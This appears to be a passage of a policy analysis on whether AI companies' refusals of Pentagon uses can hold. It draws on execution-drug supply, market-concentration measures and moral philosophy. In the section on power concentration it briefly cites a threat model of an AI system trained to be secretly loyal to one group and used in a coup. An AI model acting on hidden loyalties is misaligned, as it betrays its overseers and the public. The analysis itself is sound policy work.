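Others went to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and don't need federal approval for each product. Texas has used pentobarbital from such pharmacies since 2013. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that the compounders' trade association opposed participating in executions, but a state needs only one pharmacy willing to supply the drug. The federal government also obtained pentobarbital and, after a 17-year pause, executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021.

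States also obtained execution drugs through ordinary distributors. Virginia bought two drugs made by Mylan from a large wholesaler, Cardinal Health. Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Companies Reiterate Opposition to Participating in Executions* reports that Arkansas had a paralysing drug from a Pfizer subsidiary. Mylan responded by asking Virginia's prisons in writing for assurances about future use, a weak remedy because the prisons already had the drugs.

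Many states then made leaks in these restrictions harder to find by passing laws that hide who supplies their execution drugs and equipment. The Intercept (2023) could not establish whether prisons were using products from the four equipment makers, because of these laws and because prisons usually buy from wholesalers. South Carolina, which had been unable to buy execution drugs for years, passed a secrecy law in May 2023 and announced four months later that it had pentobarbital. This suggests that some suppliers had been willing to sell all along, as long as nobody found out.

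Alabama avoided the drug industry by using nitrogen, a common industrial gas that kills by displacing oxygen, and carried out the first nitrogen execution in January 2024. JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024) reports that Utah, South Carolina and Indiana resumed executions that year after pauses of more than a decade. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025) reports that Louisiana adopted nitrogen and ended a 15-year pause in March 2025. It also describes a firing squad execution in South Carolina.

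The number of executions in 2025 was the highest since 2009, but Florida accounts for most of the increase. It executed 19 people, up from one in 2024. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida’s Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025* counts 28 executions in the other states, not many more than the year before. Florida's supply of drugs evidently didn't limit its governor, who decides how many death warrants to sign.

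The substitutes still cause problems. El Cronista's *US reaches 39 executions in 2026* (2026) reports that Christa Pike, a Tennessee prisoner, survived two doses of pentobarbital in September 2026. In November, Alabama used injection to execute a man who had chosen nitrogen, because a judge had ruled the nitrogen procedure unconstitutional, according to Info7's *Aplican pena de muerte a tres reclusos por inyección letal* (2026).

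The refusals also hurt people outside the prisons. Riley (2017), in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs*, found that restrictions on the drugs pushed terminally ill patients who wanted a lawful assisted death towards unregulated alternatives. When Hospira stopped supplying thiopental, hospitals lost an anaesthetic too, because a company that stops supplying a general-purpose product cuts off all its customers.

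When a state was determined to execute prisoners, the refusal mostly just delayed the executions, though sometimes for a very long time. The state could wait, because prisoners often spend decades on death row anyway, but a 13-year delay would make almost any military project pointless.

### Would an AI refusal last?

Four conditions recur in these cases. The entries in the table below are judgments, and the last row applies to vendors refusing their own government.

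| Restriction | Number of suppliers | Is cheating visible? | Do states enforce it? | How soon is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest chip-making machines | One | Yes | Yes | Many years |
| Nuclear technology | Few | Often, through inspections | Yes | Years or decades |
| Execution drugs | About 25 approved makers | Less since the secrecy laws | In Europe | Months to more than a decade |
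| Arms | Many | Sometimes | Unevenly | Soon, except for advanced weapons |
| Frontier AI models | Eleven developers | The contract may be, the use isn't | No | Weeks or months |

There are few enough AI developers, especially American ones, that they can watch one another. But the drug makers' experience suggests that the number of suppliers matters less than what each gains by selling. The largest AI companies look better able to maintain a joint restriction than the standard model implies, because a defence contract is small compared with their other business and they may care more about their staff and other customers than about the contract.

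The government can raise the cost of refusing, however. No state prison department could threaten Pfizer's other business the way the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's. Drug companies that refused joined a growing group in which the last supplier took the blame, while an AI company that joins a refusal has to expect punishment from a customer that is also its government. In the invented example, a vendor that values its refusal at 2 a month and would earn 10 from the contract might also lose 50 a month in other sales if it held out.

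Cheating would be hard to detect. The Pentagon announces some of its AI suppliers, so other vendors would learn that a company had signed a contract, but they might not learn what it permits. For example, a rival couldn't have determined from the conflicting public statements about OpenAI's February agreement whether OpenAI had defected. The Pentagon also uses the models on secret networks. A reporter can sometimes trace a drug vial to the factory that filled it, but an intelligence report needn't show which model helped write it. AI vendors could hire a common auditor, as the cardboard makers did, but the Pentagon would decide whether to give the auditor clearance.

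State enforcement helps a refusal only when the customer is a foreign government. Italy, Britain and the European Union were able to reinforce a refusal to supply American prisons because they opposed the death penalty and controlled some of the factories. Washington could do the same for American AI vendors that refused a foreign ministry, with an order like the one it gave Anthropic in June 2026. But when the customer is the Pentagon, Washington can use the same power against the vendors. European officials could support a refusal by Mistral, the French developer, but the Pentagon doesn't depend on Mistral.

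Substitutes also arrive much faster than they did for execution drugs, since even open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. The states that waited longest for a new way to execute prisoners were looking for a drug that a pharmacy could mix in an afternoon, but they couldn't find a willing supplier. The Pentagon wouldn't need a willing supplier to run an open-weight model that is already published. A joint refusal would therefore have the best chance of lasting in work where a delay of months matters and older models fail, such as breaking into well-defended networks. But each vendor would also have the most to gain in that work by being the first to give in.

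## How concentrated must supply be for refusal to bind?

A joint refusal works only if every capable supplier takes part, so it is more plausible when there are few such suppliers. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of companies' squared market shares, but the index is a poor guide to whether a government can get around a refusal. According to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with a single company scores 10,000 and one with five equal companies scores 5 × 20² = 2,000. American antitrust officials, who use the index to judge mergers, consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

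### Why market shares mislead

Market share measures what a company sells now, but a government looking for a substitute needs to know what a company could and would sell. For many products the two are closely related. A steel maker with 5 percent of the market can't suddenly supply everybody, but an AI vendor with the same share can copy its model onto more chips, so one willing vendor is often enough.

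The index gives the wrong answer in each of these invented markets. The score for the four-vendor market comes from the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

| Vendors' shares | HHI | Who refuses | Can the government still get the refused use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 8,200 | The larger vendor | Yes |
| 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% | 2,600 | All but one of the smaller vendors | Yes |
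| Ten vendors with 10% each | 1,000 | All ten | No |

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, puts the concentration index for developers of frontier models at about 490 in 2025, roughly what twenty equal companies would score. That is low by antitrust standards, but the Pentagon has fewer choices because only three developers near the frontier meet its conditions for classified work.

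### A test from electricity markets

Electricity regulators have the opposite problem. Nobody can build a power station in an afternoon, so on a hot day a generator with a small market share may be indispensable. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, explains a better measure, which she and her colleagues used at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), the body that runs most of the state's grid:

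residual supply index = (total supply − largest seller's supply) / total demand

If the result is below 1, the seller is pivotal. The calculation excludes power the seller has already contracted to sell.

In the busiest hour of 2002, California needed 48,070 megawatts and had 49,474 available. The largest seller controlled 4,424 of the available megawatts, so the index was (49,474 − 4,424) / 48,070, or about 0.94. That seller had only 9 percent of the supply, but the state would have been about 3,000 megawatts short without it.

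A seller can have some power even when the index is above 1. Sheffrin found that in the summer of 2000, prices rose further above costs as the index fell. She suggested keeping the index above 1.1 for at least 95 percent of the hours in a year, partly to allow for collusion. A group of sellers can also be pivotal even if no single member is. CAISO (2019) gives a version of the index that subtracts several sellers' supply together. When CAISO tested its own market, it found adequate competition much more often after removing one or two large sellers than after removing three.

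### The same test for AI

The version below adapts the electricity test to AI, and nobody appears to have checked it against real refusals. A group of refusing vendors is pivotal for a particular use if at least one of them has a model that could do the job, and no model outside the group is good enough, permitted, and available on terms that allow the use. As an index, it would be:

(capacity of suitable models outside the group) / (capacity the use requires)

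Each seller that withheld power in California would have lowered the index a little more. But one AI vendor can usually expand to do the whole job, so the index for AI tends to stay above 1 until the last suitable vendor refuses, and then drops to zero.

| Use | Who refuses | Suitable models outside the group | Is the group pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking records about Americans | Anthropic | Grok, and perhaps others | No |
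| Linking records about Americans | Every American frontier developer | Probably American open-weight models | Probably not |
| The hardest network attacks, April 2026 | Anthropic (hypothetically) | None known until GPT-5.5 | Yes, for some weeks |
| Fully autonomous weapons, if current models are too unreliable | Anybody | None | No, since the refusers' models can't do it either |

Whether the Pentagon can replace a vendor that refuses may depend on the task. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues that the department had "plenty of options", because it had already deployed dozens of open-weight models and could use those if every big company refused. Compact's *Big Tech’s War on Democracy* suggests that if Anthropic's systems were truly superior, American leaders might decide they couldn't do without them. Both could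 be right, since open-weight models would be enough for sorting records but perhaps not for breaking into a well-defended network.

The answer also changes with time. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI providers' market power, counts three major providers serving businesses but argues that many customers depend on one because they have built their tools around its model. For such a customer, the index is zero on the day its vendor withdraws and recovers when engineers get a rival's model working.

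Capacity can also matter if computing is scarce, as it may be on a classified network. Suppose the remaining vendors could do only 80 percent of a department's work. Officials would choose which fifth to give up, and they could drop some routine translation to make room for the use the other vendors had refused. A shortage doesn't necessarily protect the people the refusal was meant to protect.

### The chance that everybody refuses

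If refusal binds only when every suitable vendor refuses, the number of such vendors matters a great deal. If each of n vendors independently refuses with probability p, the chance that all refuse is pⁿ.

| Chance that each vendor refuses | One vendor | Three vendors | Eight vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 43% |

For an even chance that every vendor refuses, each must be about 79 percent likely to refuse if there are three vendors, and about 92 percent likely if there are eight.

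Real vendors also differ in how likely they are to refuse, which makes a unanimous refusal less likely. If three vendors each refuse with probability 0.7, the chance that all three refuse is 34 percent. If two refuse with probability 0.95 and the third with probability 0.2, the average is still 0.7, but the chance falls to 18 percent. A unanimous refusal can't be more likely than a refusal by the vendor most willing to comply. In February 2026 that vendor was probably xAI.

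### When vendors influence one another

AI companies don't decide independently whether to refuse, because they hire from the same pool of engineers, who have opinions about military work. mayaakim reports in *Same Stance, Different Dance* that more than 60 OpenAI employees and 300 Google employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", opposing the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Such shared norms make companies more likely to refuse at the same time.

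Suppose there is a public outcry half the time. During an outcry each vendor refuses with probability 0.95, and otherwise with probability 0.45, so the average is still 0.7. The chance that three vendors all refuse rises from 34 to 47 percent, and for eight vendors from 6 to 33 percent. The chance that all three agree to supply the government also rises, from 3 to 8 percent. Shared norms help a refusal most when they are strong when the government asks.

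Political pressure also affects every vendor at once, and the government controls it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that every American company should have protested loudly against the threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that any that kept quiet were afraid of being next. If punishing just one company reduced the chance of refusing from 90 to 50 percent for each of three other vendors, the chance that all three refused would fall from 73 to 13 percent.

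Competition for customers may make a unanimous refusal less likely than the simple calculation implies. Schneier on Security suggests that Anthropic's reputation among civil libertarians may have been worth more to it than the lost contracts. That reward is largest for a company that refuses alone. If every vendor had refused, none would have stood out, and each would have had a stronger reason to take the Pentagon's money. The makers of execution drugs had the opposite incentive, since the last company still selling got the most blame.

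### Will there be more suppliers or fewer?

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a few companies dominated the market for general-purpose AI, and their position had not weakened during 2024. One reason was that developing a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Another was that large companies could use data from existing customers to train their next models.

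*Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, finds that the market is fragmented when measured by usage. The two may define the market differently, but new competitors did arrive in the meantime. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the study's sample, and American ones released 68. Rising costs evidently did not keep them out. Costs may still reduce the number of companies at the frontier, particularly if a single training run soon costs more than $1 billion. A government would have many more potential suppliers for tasks that last year's models can handle.

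A shortage of chips could have a similar effect. A small developer might have a suitable model and be willing to sell it, but lack the chips to run it for a large new customer. A rich government could solve this by buying or renting the chips itself, while a poorer one might have to depend on the developers that already own them.

Supply would become much more concentrated if a research lead reinforced itself. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a "data flywheel", in which people's use of a model produces data that improves the next one. If new data improves models fast enough relative to how quickly old data loses value, the market tips towards a natural monopoly. The paper argues that training on people's feedback and on data made by other models pushes the industry towards monopoly, and it suggests countering this by making companies share data.

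AI that improves itself could give a vendor a lead even without more customers. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* warns that a small advantage in such a system could multiply until nobody could catch up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme scenario in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, decides what happens next for the world. It calls this scenario speculative. Recent leads have lasted only weeks or months, which suggests that the market has not yet tipped, but this is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the research.

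Concentration looks quite different when measured by country. *Artificial Intelligence* finds that the index by developers' nationality rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. A score that high means one country produced more than half the models in the sample.

The concentration of supply by country matters most to governments outside the United States and China. A ministry in Brazil can choose among many competing companies, but the US and Chinese governments can each order all the companies in their territory to stop exporting. Together, the two governments could block a use that requires a frontier model, even though no single company could.

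### A company strong enough to stop a state

If one company gained such a lead that a government couldn't replace it, its refusal would bind, but it would also have a great deal of power over the government. A company that could stop a surveillance programme could also withhold help with air defence, or ask for favours in return for supplying it. The public would have little protection from abuse of that power except the company's good intentions.

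Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argues that no state would tolerate a vendor whose refusal could bind it. The article starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, it argues, the company controlling it could rival the American military, and the United States would have to make Anthropic accept a subordinate position, destroy the company, or remove Amodei. The article treats this as a fact about power, separate from the democratic objection to vendors' limits.

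Stratechery concedes that current models are not powerful enough to rival the military, so its argument doesn't fully explain what happened in 2026. Other vendors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms when it punished Anthropic, and a company with willing rivals can't dictate to a state. Refusing to help with two uses is also different from commanding an army, though the difference matters less as the company becomes harder to replace.

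The Strategist argues that even an oligopoly would be an unacceptable concentration of power. It reports that Altman raised the possibility of nationalisation and wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". A government that owned the only capable developer would not face refusal from an outside company. Employees could still object, but their employer would also be their government.

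Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts into one project. It predicts less racing between companies and perhaps better protection against theft, but more concentrated power. A president has limited time, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely the government can work with each. A single project would also leave fewer outside experts who could notice an AI system trained to be secretly loyal to a person or group, who could then use it in a coup. The paper tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that the answer is very unclear.

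Vendors can check a government in two ways, and supply concentration affects them differently. They can deny it a capability, which requires every suitable vendor to refuse. Or they can act as counterweights, by keeping comparable AI available to courts, journalists and opposition parties, and by having the expertise to expose abuse. This requires only that some capable vendors stay outside the government's control.

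In the table below, each vendor refuses a particular use with probability 0.7, and someone planning a coup gains control of each vendor with probability 0.3. Both figures are invented, and the calculation again assumes the vendors are independent.

| Number of vendors | Chance that all refuse the use | Chance that the plotter controls all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 30% |
| Three | 34% | 2.7% |
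| Eight | 6% | Less than 0.01% |

With only one vendor, a refusal is quite likely to constrain the government, but a plotter is also quite likely to gain control of the entire supply. With eight vendors, the government can almost certainly find a willing supplier, and a plotter is very unlikely to control them all.

The right-hand column is too optimistic if all the vendors are in one country. A president who can legally compel one American developer can probably compel the others, and a plotter might need only the best model for a few months. Forethought suggests that a single project could have built-in checks and balances, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but considers these less robust than real competition because the people in charge could remove them later.

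With three or four strong vendors, no chief executive could stop the state alone, but together the vendors could refuse something that nearly all of them found abhorrent. But for three vendors deciding independently to have a 90 percent chance of all refusing, each would have to be almost 97 percent likely to refuse. That is a lot to expect of companies that may not lawfully promise one another to hold out, and that the government can punish one at a time.

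## What does a refusal achieve if the government can get around it?

Unless every suitable vendor refuses, a determined government can usually get the AI it wants. The managers of any one vendor might therefore reason as follows:

1. If we refuse, another company will supply the same use.
2. If another company supplies it, our refusal changes nothing for the people affected.
3. We have a reason to refuse only if refusing changes something for them.

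Vendors who reason that the government will switch to another supplier would conclude that they have no reason to refuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He admits that "if I don't do it, someone else will" is very hard to challenge for anyone who judges decisions mainly or entirely by their consequences.

### Does it matter who supplies the model?

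The claim that another company will step in is a prediction, and even a likely prediction can be wrong. Another company probably would link records about Americans, but for a few weeks in April 2026 nobody outside Anthropic was known to have a model that could replace Mythos for the hardest network attacks. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) took up Glover's problem and warned against ignoring small chances of large effects. Suppose two other vendors could supply a model for the same use, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that both refuse is 4 percent. If preventing the use is worth 1,000 and the losses from refusing come to 30 (invented figures), the expected benefit of 40 exceeds the losses, so refusing is worthwhile even though it will probably fail.

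The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If three vendors each supply a use because they expect the others to, they are all right about the others, even though none of them might have supplied it otherwise. Glover saw that people could use the argument to excuse terrible behaviour. Pomona College's lecture notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), describe his solution as keeping the idea among a few specialists. A company can't do that if it has to explain a contract to thousands of employees.

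Glover's best-known example tests whether a small contribution makes no difference. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred baked beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, he has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still go hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager to be noticed. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

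The principle applies to harms that grow by degrees, but not to harms that depend on passing a threshold. For example, one more vote changes nothing for a candidate who already has enough to win. A government's access to a model for surveillance is mostly a threshold case, because one willing vendor is enough. But the system's start date, cost and accuracy do vary by degrees. Suppose a programme would wrongly flag 300,000 people a year until a later government ended it. Starting two weeks late would prevent about 11,500 of those flags, a small share of the total but still a large number.

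Glover also counted side effects. He thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A refusal could influence employees, judges and legislators in this way even if the surveillance went ahead.

Many people reject the remaining premise, that only effects on others matter. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who can take a job researching chemical weapons or leave it to a more zealous colleague. George might do less harm by taking the job, but Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be doing work he opposed. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* gives a similar objection to Glover, that acting unfairly is bad even when it burdens no one.

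Parfit argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. This gives a reason to condemn taking part that still depends on consequences. If three vendors supply an abusive programme and any one of them would have been enough, no vendor could have stopped the abuse by withdrawing alone. But the abuse would not have happened if all three had refused, so all three share responsibility.

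A vendor that refuses avoids responsibility for taking part, but may not protect anyone. Anthropic could have been right not to take part in mass surveillance even if the Pentagon later did it with Grok. Whether the refusal also helped the people it was meant to protect depends on its effects.

### Delay

A delay can prevent a use of AI if the crisis passes, or the officials who want it lose power, before a substitute is ready. The US midterm elections took place 249 days after Trump's ban on Anthropic, and the new Congress meets on day 310. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts. A surveillance project that had not started by then would have to get past hostile committees.

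Anthropic's refusal probably didn't cause a delay that long. The Pentagon needed 220 days to replace Claude in permitted work, but it could have used a willing vendor's model for surveillance within weeks. Trump will also remain president until January 2029.

A government can use the extra time too. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told senators in May that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he mentioned the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran, not the dispute with Anthropic. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion. Much of the equipment that money would buy may not need a language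 model, in which case Anthropic's refusal could hardly have held it back.

### Cost

A government that has to pay for a second vendor may give up uses it barely wants. In the earlier invented example, adding a vendor for one task costs 15 and gives the government 17 months of use. A use worth 0.3 a month is worth only 5.1 over that time, so officials would drop it. But five such uses are worth 25.5 together, so adding a vendor would be worthwhile if it could serve all five. Once the government has paid for that vendor, further uses cost very little.

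Cost was even less of a deterrent for the Pentagon because it was replacing Claude for everything. Choosing vendors willing to accept "any lawful use" therefore added little or no cost. The burden of switching fell mainly on analysts and developers doing work that Anthropic had never objected to.

### Why people believe a costly refusal

Any company can say it opposes mass surveillance. Turning down a contract is more convincing because a company that doesn't mind the use has little reason to give up the money.

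Suppose outsiders think that 30 percent of vendors seriously believe a use is dangerous. If every vendor publishes a statement against that use, nobody can tell which vendors mean it. But suppose that 80 percent of the serious vendors would give up a contract rather than allow the use, and only 10 percent of the others would. Of every 100 vendors, 24 would be serious and refuse, and 7 would refuse for other reasons. An outsider who sees a refusal can then be about 77 percent confident (24/31) that the vendor is serious.

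Anthropic warned in court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk, Citing Policy Conflicts*. But a refusal is less convincing if the company expects to profit from it. Claude soon reached the top of Apple's US app chart, and some ChatGPT users switched to it after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic could not have counted on gaining those users when it refused, but a rival that refused now might expect a similar gain.

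A vendor that accepts losses in order to refuse shows that it is sincere, but it can still be wrong. Officials also drew a different lesson from the refusal. Michael took Anthropic's policy preferences as a reason not to depend on the company. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) interprets this as a veiled reply to Amodei, who had called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

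### Employees and customers

Anthropic's refusal had its clearest effect on employees of rival companies. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Google signed the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter on 26 February, after Amodei had maintained his refusal. The letter urged both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the Pentagon was dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in".

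Nolan reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits. Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

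Employee protests did not keep Google or OpenAI out of classified work. In April, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all such work because harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google became one of the Pentagon's suppliers for classified work on 1 May. OpenAI revised its agreement in March. Pressure from employees may have contributed, but so may the loss of some customers around that time.

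The February letter's signatories said they were responding to the dispute. The April letter is harder to attribute to it. Google employees had protested against Project Maven in 2018, so some would probably have objected to classified work even without Anthropic's example.

Claude also rose in the app chart soon after the dispute, but customers may have been reacting to Trump's ban or OpenAI's deal as well as to the refusal. A high rank means that many people downloaded the app in a short time, not that they kept using it.

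### The court briefs

Outsiders filed briefs mainly because the government had punished Anthropic. If the Pentagon had changed vendors without punishing the company, Anthropic would have had much less to sue over.

In October, 17 former senior national security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They argued that Hegseth had announced the designation first and found reasons for it later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also supported a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

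Nobody knows yet whether the briefs will help. Even if they do, a ruling barring the Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic wouldn't forbid the Pentagon from using another company's model for surveillance.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could restrict the Pentagon whichever vendor it uses. Several senators introduced bills covering much the same uses as Anthropic's limits.

| Proposal in 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
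|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, 17 March) | Human authorisation for lethal strikes | Ban on using AI for mass surveillance |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, 2 June) | Ban on developing offensive, fully autonomous weapons | Ban on using AI for mass surveillance |
| HALO Act (Schiff, 8 June) | Human responsibility for any use of lethal technology | Limits on AI-powered mass surveillance |
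| Senate committee's defence bill (10 June) | Human judgment, supervision and a way to stop the weapon | Less specific protection |

The descriptions of the first two bills come from their sponsors' offices, in Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), and may make the bills sound stricter than they are. Responsible Statecraft notes that Slotkin's bill bars lethal autonomous weapons only if they lack "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It also quotes a critic who says it is misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

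Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*) that she expected the annual defence bill to include her text. The Senate committee mostly adopted a different text by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says that this text requires fail-safes, testing and records of how weapons selected their targets. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would regulate such weapons without adopting Anthropic's restriction, and it is weakest on surveillance, where a vendor's refusal is easiest to get around.

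These bills came after the refusal, but it isn't clear how much the refusal influenced them. Slotkin introduced hers 18 days after Trump's ban. *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (QOSHE, 2026), republished from The Hill, calls it Democrats' latest pushback after the break with Anthropic, but her own announcement does not mention the company. Schiff said "the past few months" had shown an urgent need for limits (Güldoğan, 2026, *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*).

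The proposals also had other causes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and members of both parties had tried in 2023 to ban nuclear launches by AI. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) connects Senator Mark Kelly's contribution to the bill with the military's growing use of AI. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) says that the Iran war and the firing of military leaders had strained relations between Congress and the Pentagon. The dispute probably brought the surveillance proposals forward, but much of the text on weapons predates it.

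None of these restrictions was law by late November. The House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate had not passed its own. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the defence and spending bills together. If it doesn't finish before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals, though Democrats will then control both chambers.

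### How a refusal can backfire

A vendor that leaves can no longer object from inside the government. Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks, where its staff might have warned officials about misuse or unreliable results. Axios reported that OpenAI wanted its researchers to get security clearance so they could follow how the Pentagon used its models and advise on risks. If officials agreed, OpenAI gained a kind of influence that Anthropic gave up.

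Anthropic may not have had much influence to lose, since it couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. It also kept some access elsewhere in government, as the NSA's use of Mythos shows.

A less careful vendor may also take over, as the more zealous colleague would in Williams's example. Because the Pentagon removed Claude completely, any difference in quality affects the permitted work as well as the two refused uses. If the replacement makes more mistakes when identifying targets, people could die because of a refusal that was meant to make military AI safer. Nobody has published test results that show whether it does make more mistakes. OpenAI has published limits of its own, while xAI accepted "all lawful use" without publicly announcing similar ones.

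Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 raises the same difficulty. Nolan reports that Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft took over work on drone footage. Google avoided taking part, but its employees could no longer influence how the system developed.

Other companies may learn that refusing is dangerous. Trump boasted of firing Anthropic "like dogs", according to Thubron in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*. The 17 former officials argued that no company could promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Anthropic gave a similar warning, according to Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Even a vendor that shares Anthropic's objections might now keep quiet or write its limits so vaguely that officials can ignore them.

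There is limited evidence so far that punishing one vendor deters others from refusing. Google accepted lawful-use terms before the ban on Anthropic, so fear of punishment can't explain that decision. Anthropic's success on the stock market since the ban may reassure large vendors, though not small ones that depend on government contracts. If punishment does make refusals rarer, people will have more reason to take the next one seriously.

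A refusal can also lead the government to depend less on any one vendor. The Pentagon went from one frontier model on its classified networks to several, and under its June rules, agencies are to buy from more than one supplier. Contractors can do the same. When Lockheed Martin stopped using Claude, it expected "minimal impacts" because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor", according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

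Anthropic's refusal was only part of the reason the Pentagon turned to several vendors. Before the break, the Pentagon already planned to put several companies' models on GenAI.mil, and Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. But the ban forced officials to approve rivals for classified work and rebuild systems around them within months. If OpenAI now refused a use, the Pentagon could turn to Google or SpaceX without repeating most of that work.
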